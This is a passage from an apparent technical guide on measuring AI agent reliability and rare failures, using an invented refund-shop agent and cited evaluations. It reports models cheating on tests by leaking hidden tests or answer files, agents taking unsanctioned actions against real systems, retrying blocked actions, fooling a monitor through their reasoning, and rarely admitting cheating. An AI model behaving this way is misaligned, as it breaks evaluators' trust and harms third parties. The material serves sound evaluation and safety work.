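The predictability score distorts the comparison in the other direction. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent always claims to be 100% confident, this score equals its accuracy. An overconfident agent can therefore score higher on reliability by solving more tasks, without getting better at recognising its failures. This probably helps explain the correlation of about 0.92 between accuracy and overall reliability across the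 15 agents.

Correcting one formula also had a large effect. In the preprint, any task with both successes and failures got an outcome consistency of 0, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. The researchers corrected this after four readers noticed the mistake. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's announcement of the preprint, had reported outcome consistencies of 30% to 75%, while the final range was 55% to 87%. The set of models and the test software also changed, so the correction does not account for the whole difference.

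The researchers chose their metrics before running the experiments, which makes it less likely that they picked ones to fit their claim. They also acknowledge that the slower progress could still be fast, since a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect progress to stay linear, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

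There is good evidence that accuracy alone does not determine how consistently an agent behaves, since agents with equal accuracy differ in consistency. How far consistency lags behind accuracy is much less certain. The estimate depends on how the researchers weight metrics that start near their maximum, and half of each score comes from only 26 τ-bench tasks.

### Successes by forbidden means

An average also depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same kind of agent software.

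METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR scored such runs:

| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
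|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the same credit for finding the answer as for working it out. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which were especially informative. It also raises a model's score if the model cheats mainly where it would otherwise fail.

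METR judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. OpenAI supplied those results and had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures also depend on METR noticing the cheating, because a run with undetected cheating counts as an ordinary success.

Cheating can also go unnoticed in a benchmark with an exact grader. When Princeton's researchers audited their GAIA setup, they found that the agent could open a file containing the correct answers. In many other cases, it went to a website with a copy of the benchmark. A grader that only compares the final answer marks these runs correct. The researchers blocked both sources for their final results.

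Suppose the invented shop's agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening an order, but skipped this step in 15 of its 240 successful runs. The refunds were correct, so these runs passed the database query. The success rate is 80% if they count as successes, 75% if they count as failures and 78.9% if the team leaves them out. For a decision about release, the team should count them as failures, because a fraudster could exploit the skipped check. It should also report the 15 separately, because failing to refund and refunding without an identity check need different fixes.

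### A different mix of tasks

The average changes with the mix of tasks even if the agent stays the same. Suppose 40 of the invented shop's 60 tasks are routine refunds and 20 need an employee's approval. The agent succeeds in 190 of 200 routine runs (95%) and 50 of 100 approval runs (50%), for a total of 240 out of 300 (80%). A second invented agent succeeds in 85% of routine runs and 70% of approval runs, so it also averages 80%.

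| Share of routine tasks | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| 67%, as in the test | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 83.5% |

The first agent is 7 points better if nine in ten real messages are routine, but the second is 5 points better if only half are. The team can count the two kinds of message in its records and weight the results by their shares. It should also publish the success rate for each kind, because the mix may change, for example after a price rise pushes more refunds over $100.

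Published scores also depend on how tasks are weighted. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA and 79.5% on the airline tasks. The tracker weights the two benchmarks equally and reports 71.1%. Weighting every task equally would give about 65%, because GAIA has more than six times as many tasks. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares one agent's equal-weight average with another's task-weighted average could mistake a difference in weighting for progress.

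Removing faulty tasks also changes the mix of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found consistently higher accuracy on the 26 clean airline tasks than on all 50. METR's suite has too few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so a few results can considerably shift the estimate for the longest tasks.

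### The case for a single number

There are still good reasons to keep one main number. A team choosing between two agents needs a ranking, and twelve metrics often don't provide one, because each agent does better on some. Choosing one number in advance also makes it harder to pick whichever metric happened to improve. Suppose a new version of an agent is no different from the old one, and a team compares them on twelve independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one metric shows a difference is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Real metrics overlap, which usually lowers this figure, but a developer who can choose what to publish will often find something that improved.

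The protection disappears if the team can adjust the number after seeing the results. Before the first run, the invented shop's team should write down the weights for routine and approval tasks, the value of k and how it will score a correct refund reached by a forbidden route. The team can still use later calculations to decide what to investigate, but it should label them as chosen after seeing the results.

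The shop could use its success rate, weighted to match real messages, as its main number. It should also report the uncertainty interval for that rate, separate rates for routine and approval tasks, pass^3, and the number of runs in which the agent broke a rule. It should list the scripted checks separately, because pooling them with runs can hide a broken gate. It should also give an upper bound on the rate of severe harm, even if no run has caused any.

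## Rare and severe failures

In the invented shop's 300 runs, the model never requested an over-limit refund, but the true rate may still be above zero. An agent that makes such a request in 1 conversation out of 500 has a 55% chance of making none in 300 runs, and it would make about 200 in 100,000 conversations.

### What zero failures can show

If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

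(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs would be less than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

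For the shop's 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. The team can therefore rule out rates much above 1%, but the results are still compatible with about 1,000 attempts in 100,000 conversations. Lower bounds quickly become expensive. At the shop's invented cost of $2 per run:

| Upper bound to show | Clean runs needed | Cost of the runs | Attempts it allows in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
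| 1 in 100 | 299 | $598 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $5,990 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $59,912 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $599,144 | 1 |

Accepting a lower confidence level only modestly reduces the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies trained by trial and error, uses 90% confidence and needs about 45 clean runs to show a failure rate below 5%. At 95% confidence, it would need 59.

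A single failure raises the number of runs needed for an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 from 29,956 to about 47,400. With one failure in 300 runs, the upper bound is about 1.6%. The team can't discard the failure and start a new count with the same agent. If it changes the agent in response, it can start a new count, but it has to pay for a new set of runs.

Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, also calculates how strongly a clean result favours one possible harm rate over another. For a set of 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so a clean result would provide little evidence for either rate. Even one harmful answer among the 520 would favour 0.5% over 1%, because more than one would be expected at either rate.

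### Five runs of 60 tasks are not 300 conversations

The formula assumes independent runs, but the shop ran each of its 60 tasks five times. Suppose that 1 in 50 kinds of customer message leads the agent to request an over-limit refund half the time, and the rest never do, so the overall rate is 1%. With 300 different messages, the chance of seeing no such request would be 4.9%. With 60 messages run five times each, it is 31%, mainly because the 60 messages may include none of the dangerous kind.

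The intraclass correlation can't be estimated when every run gives the same result, so the team should count tasks instead of runs, as if each task either always or never produced an attempt. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. It holds however the risk is spread over messages, as long as the 60 tasks are independent random draws. If the tasks came from 12 templates and all variants of a template behaved alike, the bound would be 22%.

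The 29,956 runs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 should therefore be 29,956 different tasks. At the shop's invented prices of $30 to write a task and $2 to run it, they would cost almost $960,000. A team that can draw tasks automatically from its message archive will pay much less if it can also grade them automatically, as the shop can for over-limit requests.

### The bound covers only what the team sampled

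Suppose 1% of the shop's real customers are fraudsters who push for money they aren't owed, and the agent requests an over-limit refund in 20% of their conversations. The overall rate is then 0.2%, or 200 attempts in 100,000 conversations. If testers simulate only honest customers, they could run 29,956 conversations without seeing an attempt and report an upper bound of 10 in 100,000. That bound would be correct for honest customers, but the shop's actual rate would be 20 times higher.

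Testing with more honest customers would not reveal this, however many were added. The team has to decide which kinds of conversation the bound should cover and then sample from them, for example from recent messages that employees flagged as suspicious. Fraudsters change their approach when it fails, so last year's messages may not represent next year's. A clean record applies only to the model tested, so the team has to repeat the runs when it changes models.

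### AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a severe failure often enough to estimate its rate. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which seven models worked on a security challenge in simulated networks. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

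Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) included at least one unsanctioned action. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be 4.5% to 14.4%.

Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by the 122 runs gives 15.6%, which is not a probability because one run can contain several actions. An agent that has begun such an activity tends to take further actions, and investigators can count one long activity as two actions or as five. AISI writes that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. The probability of an unsanctioned action can be estimated per run, because AISI repeated whole runs and each one either contains such an action or doesn't.

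Even these runs were not fully independent. One agent left material online that later agents found and reused, so a failure in one run made failures in others more likely. The harness can't reset the internet before each run as it can a simulated network. The Wilson interval therefore understates the uncertainty, and the published counts are not enough to calculate by how much.

The pooled 8.2% also hides large differences between models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's:

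| Model | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% range if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | Up to 6.6% |

The 8.2% is a pooled rate that depends on how many runs each model happened to get, and it does not describe any one of them. If Mythos 5 had done all 122 runs at its observed rate, about 26 would have included an unsanctioned action. The pooled rate would then have been about two and a half times as high, even though no model had changed. The last row also pools models, with 44 clean runs split among five of them. If each had about nine, the upper bound for any one model would be roughly 30%.

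These rates don't carry over to ordinary use. The public versions of the models have their classifiers on, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. That probably encouraged rule-breaking, although agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed. All the runs used versions of one challenge, so they can't show how the rate varies between tasks.

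A count of failures can also be too low because the reviewers missed some. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a language-model monitor searched the trajectories of other cyber evaluations for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. It found that every model tested had attempted such actions. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Asking the agents could not replace the monitor, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

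The zero-failure bound also needs correcting when a monitor misses some failures. If a monitor catches 70% of failures and flags none in 300 runs, the upper bound is 1% for the rate of detected failures and 1% / 0.7, or about 1.4%, for the rate of all failures. The invented shop doesn't need this correction for over-limit requests because code can find them without error in the recorded tool calls.

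### Extrapolating from the riskiest messages

Plain sampling records only whether a run failed, so it does not distinguish a message that could never lead to a forbidden refund from one that leads to it once in 1,000 runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability of failure for each query, then forecast the highest probability among many more queries than they tested.

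They convert each query's probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, the highest scores of many distributions follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer queries. Suppose that, in the invented shop, 1 message in 100 gives the agent at least a 0.1% chance of requesting an over-limit refund, and 1 in 1,000 gives it at least a 1% chance. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line, it falls by another third each time the messages become ten times rarer. The method therefore forecasts that 1 message in 10,000 gives the agent at least a 4.6% chance, and 1 in 100,000 at least a 13% chance.

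Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction.

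The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment, and that the test is large enough to include the part of the distribution where the line holds. With only ten points, one unusual query can change the line's slope. The experiments extrapolated the line by at most three orders of magnitude and did not include attackers who adapt to the model.

The cost of measuring each probability is another obstacle for agents. Most of the experiments used the probability of one specific harmful text, which software can calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling. Many different conversations can end in an over-limit refund, so the shop would have to run each message many times. Running 1,000 messages 100 times each would cost $200,000, and if no run contained an attempt, the shop could not fit a line. Jones and colleagues also forecast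 power-seeking and similar behaviour, but they measured it with multiple-choice questions and note that a model may behave differently on open-ended tasks.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

With *importance sampling*, a team deliberately samples from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given query as

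estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Testers can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an altered version that gives them more often. Each answer x has a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model produces it and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. The estimate is the sum of the harmful answers' weights divided by the total number of samples. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered one once in 10, with every harmful answer made 1,000 times as likely. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is about 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

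The altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original can. If it never produces one kind of harmful answer, the estimate leaves that kind out. Angell and colleagues made refusals less likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, then mixed in some of the original model's probabilities so that the altered model could still produce all of the original's answers. On five open-weight chat models, their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

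Testing each query only once can miss most of the queries that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it answered each once with greedy decoding. Sampling 10,000 answers to each query produced at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them.

The method is harder to use with agents because a trajectory's weight is the product of the ratios for every token in it. If the two models' probabilities differed by 1% at each of 2,000 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight would differ from 1 by a factor of more than 400 million. A few trajectories with huge weights can then determine the result. The estimate is still right on average, but most estimates are too low and a few are far too high.

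Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address this problem with agents in mind. They train a copy of the model to fail more often and keep it closer to the original whenever the weights become too uneven. They tested over 300 rare events, some with a probability of 1 in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the cost of training. But these events were properties of short texts, chosen because the researchers could verify the true probabilities, and the models were GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. The results do not show that the method works for a frontier agent that makes dozens of tool calls.

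In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one, and repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Using this method on an agent would also require saving the state of its tools and database and continuing from there.

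All three methods need access to the model's internals, so they are of little use to a team that uses a hosted one. They also estimate the risk for a given input, so the shop would still have to find out how often customers send such inputs.

### Searching for a failure

In *adversarial search*, testers or other models try to make the agent fail, adjusting their messages based on its replies. If a tester finds that the invented shop's agent requests $140 in 3 of 10 runs when the customer claims to be the store manager, the team learns that the failure is possible and how to reproduce it. The team can't use the 30% to estimate the failure rate in 100,000 conversations, because it doesn't know how many customers will make that claim.

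Jones and colleagues point out that search can mislead by finding a failure so rare that no customer would ever trigger it, or by missing a common one because it tried the wrong kind of input. When people attack deliberately, the frequency of a failure depends on the attackers as well as the agent. If a fraudster posts the manager trick online, it could go from one conversation a year to hundreds a day. Knowing that this kind of failure exists is therefore often enough reason to act.

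An unsuccessful search can also be evidence of safety, but only if the search would probably have succeeded against an unsafe agent. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed search is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the search succeeded against 90% of both, a failure would not help tell them apart. The shop could check which case applies by running the same search on a deliberately weakened version of its agent, for instance one with the refund rule deleted from its prompt.

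### What to gate and what to estimate

A gate is the right safeguard when code can recognise a harm exactly and the tolerable rate is too low for any affordable test to verify. If the invented shop could accept at most one unapproved refund of unlimited size in 100,000 conversations, it would need almost 300,000 clean runs, all on different tasks, and would have to repeat them after every model change. A gate blocks the refund however often the model requests it, and scripted checks can test the gate at almost no cost. Deleting production data and contacting systems outside a test should also be gated. AISI is now building finer network controls into its cyber tests instead of relying on the agents to stay within the test's limits.

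Other harms depend on facts or meaning that code can't check, such as whether a lamp arrived broken. The shop has to estimate how often its agent pays false claims. A rough estimate, which would be inadequate for unlimited refunds, is good enough here because the gate caps unapproved refunds at $100 per order. Even if the agent wrongly paid in 4.9% of conversations, the upper bound from 60 tasks without such a mistake, the average loss would be at most $4.90 per conversation.

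The hardest harms to test for are severe ones that code can't reliably recognise. For example, the agent might tell a customer that a lamp with a damaged battery is safe to charge. Testing directly for a rate of 1 in a million would take about 3 million clean runs. But if only 1 conversation in 1,000 is about a damaged battery, the team can test just those. After 2,995 clean runs on different messages of this kind, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 for these conversations and 1 in a million overall.

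This saving assumes that the agent doesn't give the dangerous advice in other conversations and that the share of 1 in 1,000 is right. If a bad batch of lamps raised the share to 1 in 100, the overall bound would be ten times as high, even though the agent had not changed. For a harm this severe, the shop could also send every message that mentions a battery to an employee. It would then need to estimate only how often customers describe the problem without using the word "battery".

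## Rerunning an agent from a saved point

None of the invented shop's 300 runs contained an attempt at an over-limit refund, and most never came near one. If the team ran more full conversations, it would pay mainly for uneventful ones. But the harness has saved every trajectory, so the team can replay the recorded tool calls through a changed gate, let the model act again while the tools return recorded answers, or restore a run to one point and let the agent continue from there many times.

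### Replaying a recorded run through new code

In a *replay*, a program sends the actions in a recorded trajectory through a gate or grader without calling the agent's model. If the gate or grader is ordinary code, the same recording always produces the same verdicts. The shop can replay its runs to regrade them after fixing a query, or to look for rules that block harmless actions, as Yu and colleagues did.

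In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) use replay to turn a recorded failure into a scripted check. Their software records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. The developer then chooses which steps run with new code, and the others return their recorded outputs. In one of their six examples, an agent based the size of a refund on the order's ID number. The test sends that recorded request to a refund tool with a new cap and passes only if the cap blocks the refund. If the refund tool also returned its recorded output, the test would fail whether or not the cap worked, because the new code would never run.

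To see which programming mistakes such tests catch, Chawla and Koul made 192 slightly altered versions of the six corrected tools. The tests detected 51. Another 110 were undetectable with these recordings, for example because "more than" had become "at least" and the recorded amount was above the limit, so both versions gave the same result. The other 31 still blocked the action and changed only details that the tests ignored on purpose. Because each recording contains only one input, replays can't replace the shop's boundary tests. The researchers wrote all six examples and used simulated models, so the results don't show how many real faults the method would find.

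A replay can't show what the agent would have done after an action was denied. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models attacked real systems during misconfigured security exercises. Anthropic ran the recorded actions through a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, and the classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. But after the first denial, the rest of the recording no longer describes what would have happened. When Anthropic let the model continue from a denial, the model often tried a similar action, which the classifier also blocked.

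Replay is better suited to testing a monitor, because the team can change one part of the monitor's input and keep the rest the same. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described the targets as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Both the classifier and the monitor are models, so their verdicts may vary slightly between replays.

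### Recorded tool answers

With recorded tool answers, the model generates new actions, but the tools return what they returned in an earlier run. This removes variation from the tools and avoids calls to live services. The method stops working as soon as the agent makes an unrecorded call. If the recording of the lamp task contains only an order lookup and a $64 refund, an agent that first checks the delivery status gets no answer.

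Agents often take different steps even when they reach the same result. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 on each of 50 made-up data problems. All three runs reached the same final decision on 84% of the problems, but they used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. On 44%, the runs did not all use the same set of tools. Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, and newer ones may vary less.

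Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, measured how often recordings fail to cover a model's calls. They recorded answers from 993 real tools, then tested a small model and 15 further-trained versions of it against the recordings. Of 124,765 calls, 33.1% matched a recorded call exactly, and a language model judged another 18.4% equivalent to one. For 13.8%, the language model made up an answer based on similar recordings. The remaining 34.7% received an error. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had selected tools that store nothing between calls. The shop's order lookup does depend on earlier calls, since it has to show any refund the agent has just made.

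The team must decide in advance how to handle an unrecorded call. Lu and colleagues return an error when no recording is close enough. They built each task from a recorded trajectory, so the answers for at least one correct solution are always available. However, an agent that finds another correct solution may fail. Made-up answers avoid this problem but may be wrong. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel planning, logs them separately so that researchers can later replace them with real ones. Discarding every run that makes an unrecorded call would be worse, because the remaining runs would be those that most resemble the recorded one.

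The shop has a working test database, so it should run most tools on it. It could use recorded answers for services it can't reset, such as a delivery company's tracking page, and report how many calls had no recording.

### Sampling continuations from a saved state

In *continuation sampling*, the team restores a moment just before a possible failure and lets the agent continue from it many times. If the failure can happen only after that moment, then

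P(attempt) = P(reaching the state) × P(attempt from that state)

In the invented shop, 6 of the 300 runs reach a dispute over the limit, in which the customer has heard about the $100 limit and insists on more. The team saves each of these runs when the dispute begins and samples 200 continuations, about 33 from each. In 30 of them, the agent attempts an over-limit refund. The estimate is

6/300 × 30/200 = 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003, or 0.3%

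At that rate, 300 full runs would contain 0.9 attempts on average and have about a 40% chance of containing none, so the clean result was unsurprising. At the same rate, 100,000 conversations would contain about 300 attempts.

The 0.3% estimate covers only attempts that follow a dispute. The agent could also request $640 for the $64 lamp because of a misplaced digit, grant a customer's first request for $140 without mentioning the limit, or follow an instruction hidden in an order note. The 294 runs without a dispute contained no attempts, but even if they were independent, the upper bound on the rate of these other attempts would be about 1%, more than three times the estimate. The team should report 0.3% as the rate of attempts after a dispute and treat the total rate as unknown but probably higher.

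### Why six starting states limit the precision

If the 200 continuations were independent, the 15% would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. But continuations from the same dispute share the same customer, order and earlier messages. Suppose two of the six disputes led to an attempt in 45% of continuations and the other four never did. The average would still be 15%, but the standard error, calculated from the six rates, would be 9.5 points. Unlimited continuations from the same six disputes would reduce it only to 9.3 points. If a third of all disputes led to attempts at the 45% rate, another six disputes would have about a 9% chance of including none of them. Anthropic says of its own experiments that more samples from the same actions would add little precision because such samples are highly correlated.

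The probability of reaching a dispute is also uncertain. Six of 300 independent runs reached one, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. Even if the 15% were exact, the final estimate could range from 0.14% to 0.64%.

Continuation sampling is still more precise than the original runs alone. At a true rate of 0.3%, 300 full runs have a standard error of 0.32 percentage points. Adding the continuations reduces it to 0.21 points if the disputes differ in risk as much as in this example, and to 0.13 if they are all equally risky. The team would need about 670 full runs to get the same precision without continuations in the first case, and about 1,700 in the second.

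These figures assume that the six disputes came from different tasks. With five runs per task, they could have come from as few as two, and the estimate would be based on only two situations. To improve the estimate, the team should collect more disputes and sample fewer continuations from each. It can write tasks that are likely to produce disputes, but it still has to use tasks that represent customers' real messages to estimate how often disputes occur.

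### Resampling a final diagnosis

Continuation sampling is easiest at the last step of a run, where no tool calls follow. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) did this in *Divergent Paths* with AgentClinic, a benchmark in which an agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. For each of four models, they chose 20 cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and took ten runs of each. They restored every conversation to the point just before the diagnosis and sampled the diagnosis ten times, which gave 2,000 diagnoses per model.

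| Model | Runs where all ten diagnoses got the same grade | Runs where 3 to 7 of the ten were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For GPT-5.6-Terra, the interview almost always determined whether the diagnosis would be correct, so a developer improving that agent should study how its interviews differ. GPT-5-mini's diagnosis could be right or wrong by chance after the same interview, so its final step needs attention as well.

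A result can be uncertain even when all ten grades match. If a diagnosis has a 95% chance of being correct, all ten samples will be correct about 60% of the time. The percentages also apply only to cases with mixed results, because the researchers left out cases that a model always or never solved.

The team can use the same method to find an earlier turning point by sampling from several moments in one run. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) does this within a model's reasoning on a single question, sampling 16 continuations from each point. In the shop, if the attempt rate jumped after one customer message, the team would know to investigate that message.

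### What a saved state must contain

A diagnosis depends only on the conversation, but the refund agent's next action may also depend on the database. Suppose the customer had received $40 when the dispute began and $100 by the end of the run. If the team restores the conversation but not the database, the agent will look up the order and find $60 in refunds that it hasn't made yet.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planarian* that a saved state has to include files, running processes and data on remote services, and that the conversation has to match them. Remote services often can't save their state, so their software records how to reverse each supported change, for example by keeping the old values of a database row. This works for a database but not for an email already sent to a customer.

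The team also has to restore the simulated customer's instructions and conversation history, and reset the clock so that approvals don't expire between the original run and the continuation. Each continuation needs a separate copy of everything, or a refund in one will appear in the next. *DeltaBox* (2026) does this for files and processes by freezing a copy of the agent's processes and starting several continuations from it, each with a private view of the files.

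The model's earlier reasoning may be impossible to save, because some models don't expose it. Of the three models in Gill and colleagues' main experiments, only Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking does. If the agent's software normally passes that reasoning back to the model, leaving it out changes the model's input. Gill and colleagues found that Qwen's reasoning did not help predict whether a run would succeed once they knew the actions and tool results. This suggests that omitting the reasoning loses little, but they tested only one model on one benchmark, and the omission could still change the agent's next action.

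The team can check its saved states by restoring each of the 300 runs after the customer's first message and continuing it once. About 80% of the continuations should succeed, as in the original runs. If only 60% do, the saved states are probably missing something important.

### Anthropic's resampled incidents

Anthropic used continuation sampling to investigate why its models had attacked real systems. One of them, an internal research model, recognised the name of a real company during the attack, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic resampled up to ten actions from that moment, the model backed off in only 5.5% of continuations, so the recording alone would wrongly suggest that the model usually stops when it recognises a real target.

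The model might still have stopped eventually, despite the low rate. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, half of the continuations would end within about 120 actions, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

It also edited the evidence in the transcripts and measured whether the models acted differently:

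| Model | Edit | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Fictitious company name in place of the real one | Backed off in 0% of continuations, down from 5.5% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real, such as certificate details | No clear change |
| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the host was on the public internet | Stopped uploading malicious software by the original route |
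| Opus 4.7 | Registration record of a years-old business | Acted against the target in 67% of continuations, compared with 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner saying that access was not permitted | Acted against the target in 23%, mostly by only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator prohibiting access | Took no action against the target |

The results for Mythos 5 show why the team should measure actions as well as statements. After signs of a real system were added just before the model committed to the upload, it said the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them. Even after the explicit statement, it searched for a simulated way to upload the software in 22% of continuations.

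Opus 4.7 had already described its target as real, so further proof of this made no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission changed its behaviour. A team that had tested only the registration record might have concluded that nothing in the transcript could change what the model did.

### Whether the model would have met this history

An edited transcript may contain a combination of events that the model would never meet in real use, so its response may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Anthropic acknowledges this problem. It could not restore the real internet, so another Claude model made up the tool results in continuations of several turns. The transcripts also already contained harmful actions, which the model may simply have continued.

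There is some evidence that inserting even neutral text can change an agent's behavior, and that the effect of inserted text depends on how recent it is. When Anthropic inserted a neutral sentence into the internal research model's reasoning, the share of continuations in which the model backed off rose from 5.5% to 14%. The insertion itself may have contributed to this increase, although chance could explain some of it. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of continuations when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing in its input, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

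A neutral edit is a useful control because it shows how much of a change comes from editing alone. For the internal research model, a sentence saying that the target was real raised the rate to 100%, far more than the neutral sentence did. This comparison is stronger evidence than any single rate. Anthropic still trusts its resampling results less than the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting that reasoning and those answers. Resampling, however, doesn't depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly.

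The objection is much weaker for the invented shop's six disputes, because the agent produced those conversations itself and the team restored them without edits. It becomes stronger if the team reuses the disputes to test a different model. When Anthropic had Opus 5 continue other models' transcripts from a chosen point, Opus 5 declined to proceed in every continuation of Mythos 5's transcript and in almost none of the internal research model's. A new model might also handle customers differently and reach disputes in 1% or 5% of runs instead of 2%. The team would need new full runs to measure that rate and to produce new disputes to continue from.

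## What results from a simulated environment show

Every run in the invented shop so far took place in a *simulated environment*, where the tools, users or systems are built for the test and actions have no effect outside it. A language model played the customer, and the refunds went into a test database. The 80% success rate was measured with that customer and that database, so the same agent may do better or worse in a *live environment*, where actions affect real systems or people.

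### Stubs, replicas, imitated tools and simulated users

The simplest substitute for a tool is a *stub*, a program that returns a fixed answer. If the shop's stub for the payment service returns "refund completed" for every request, the agent never encounters an expired card, so the test can't show how it would handle one.

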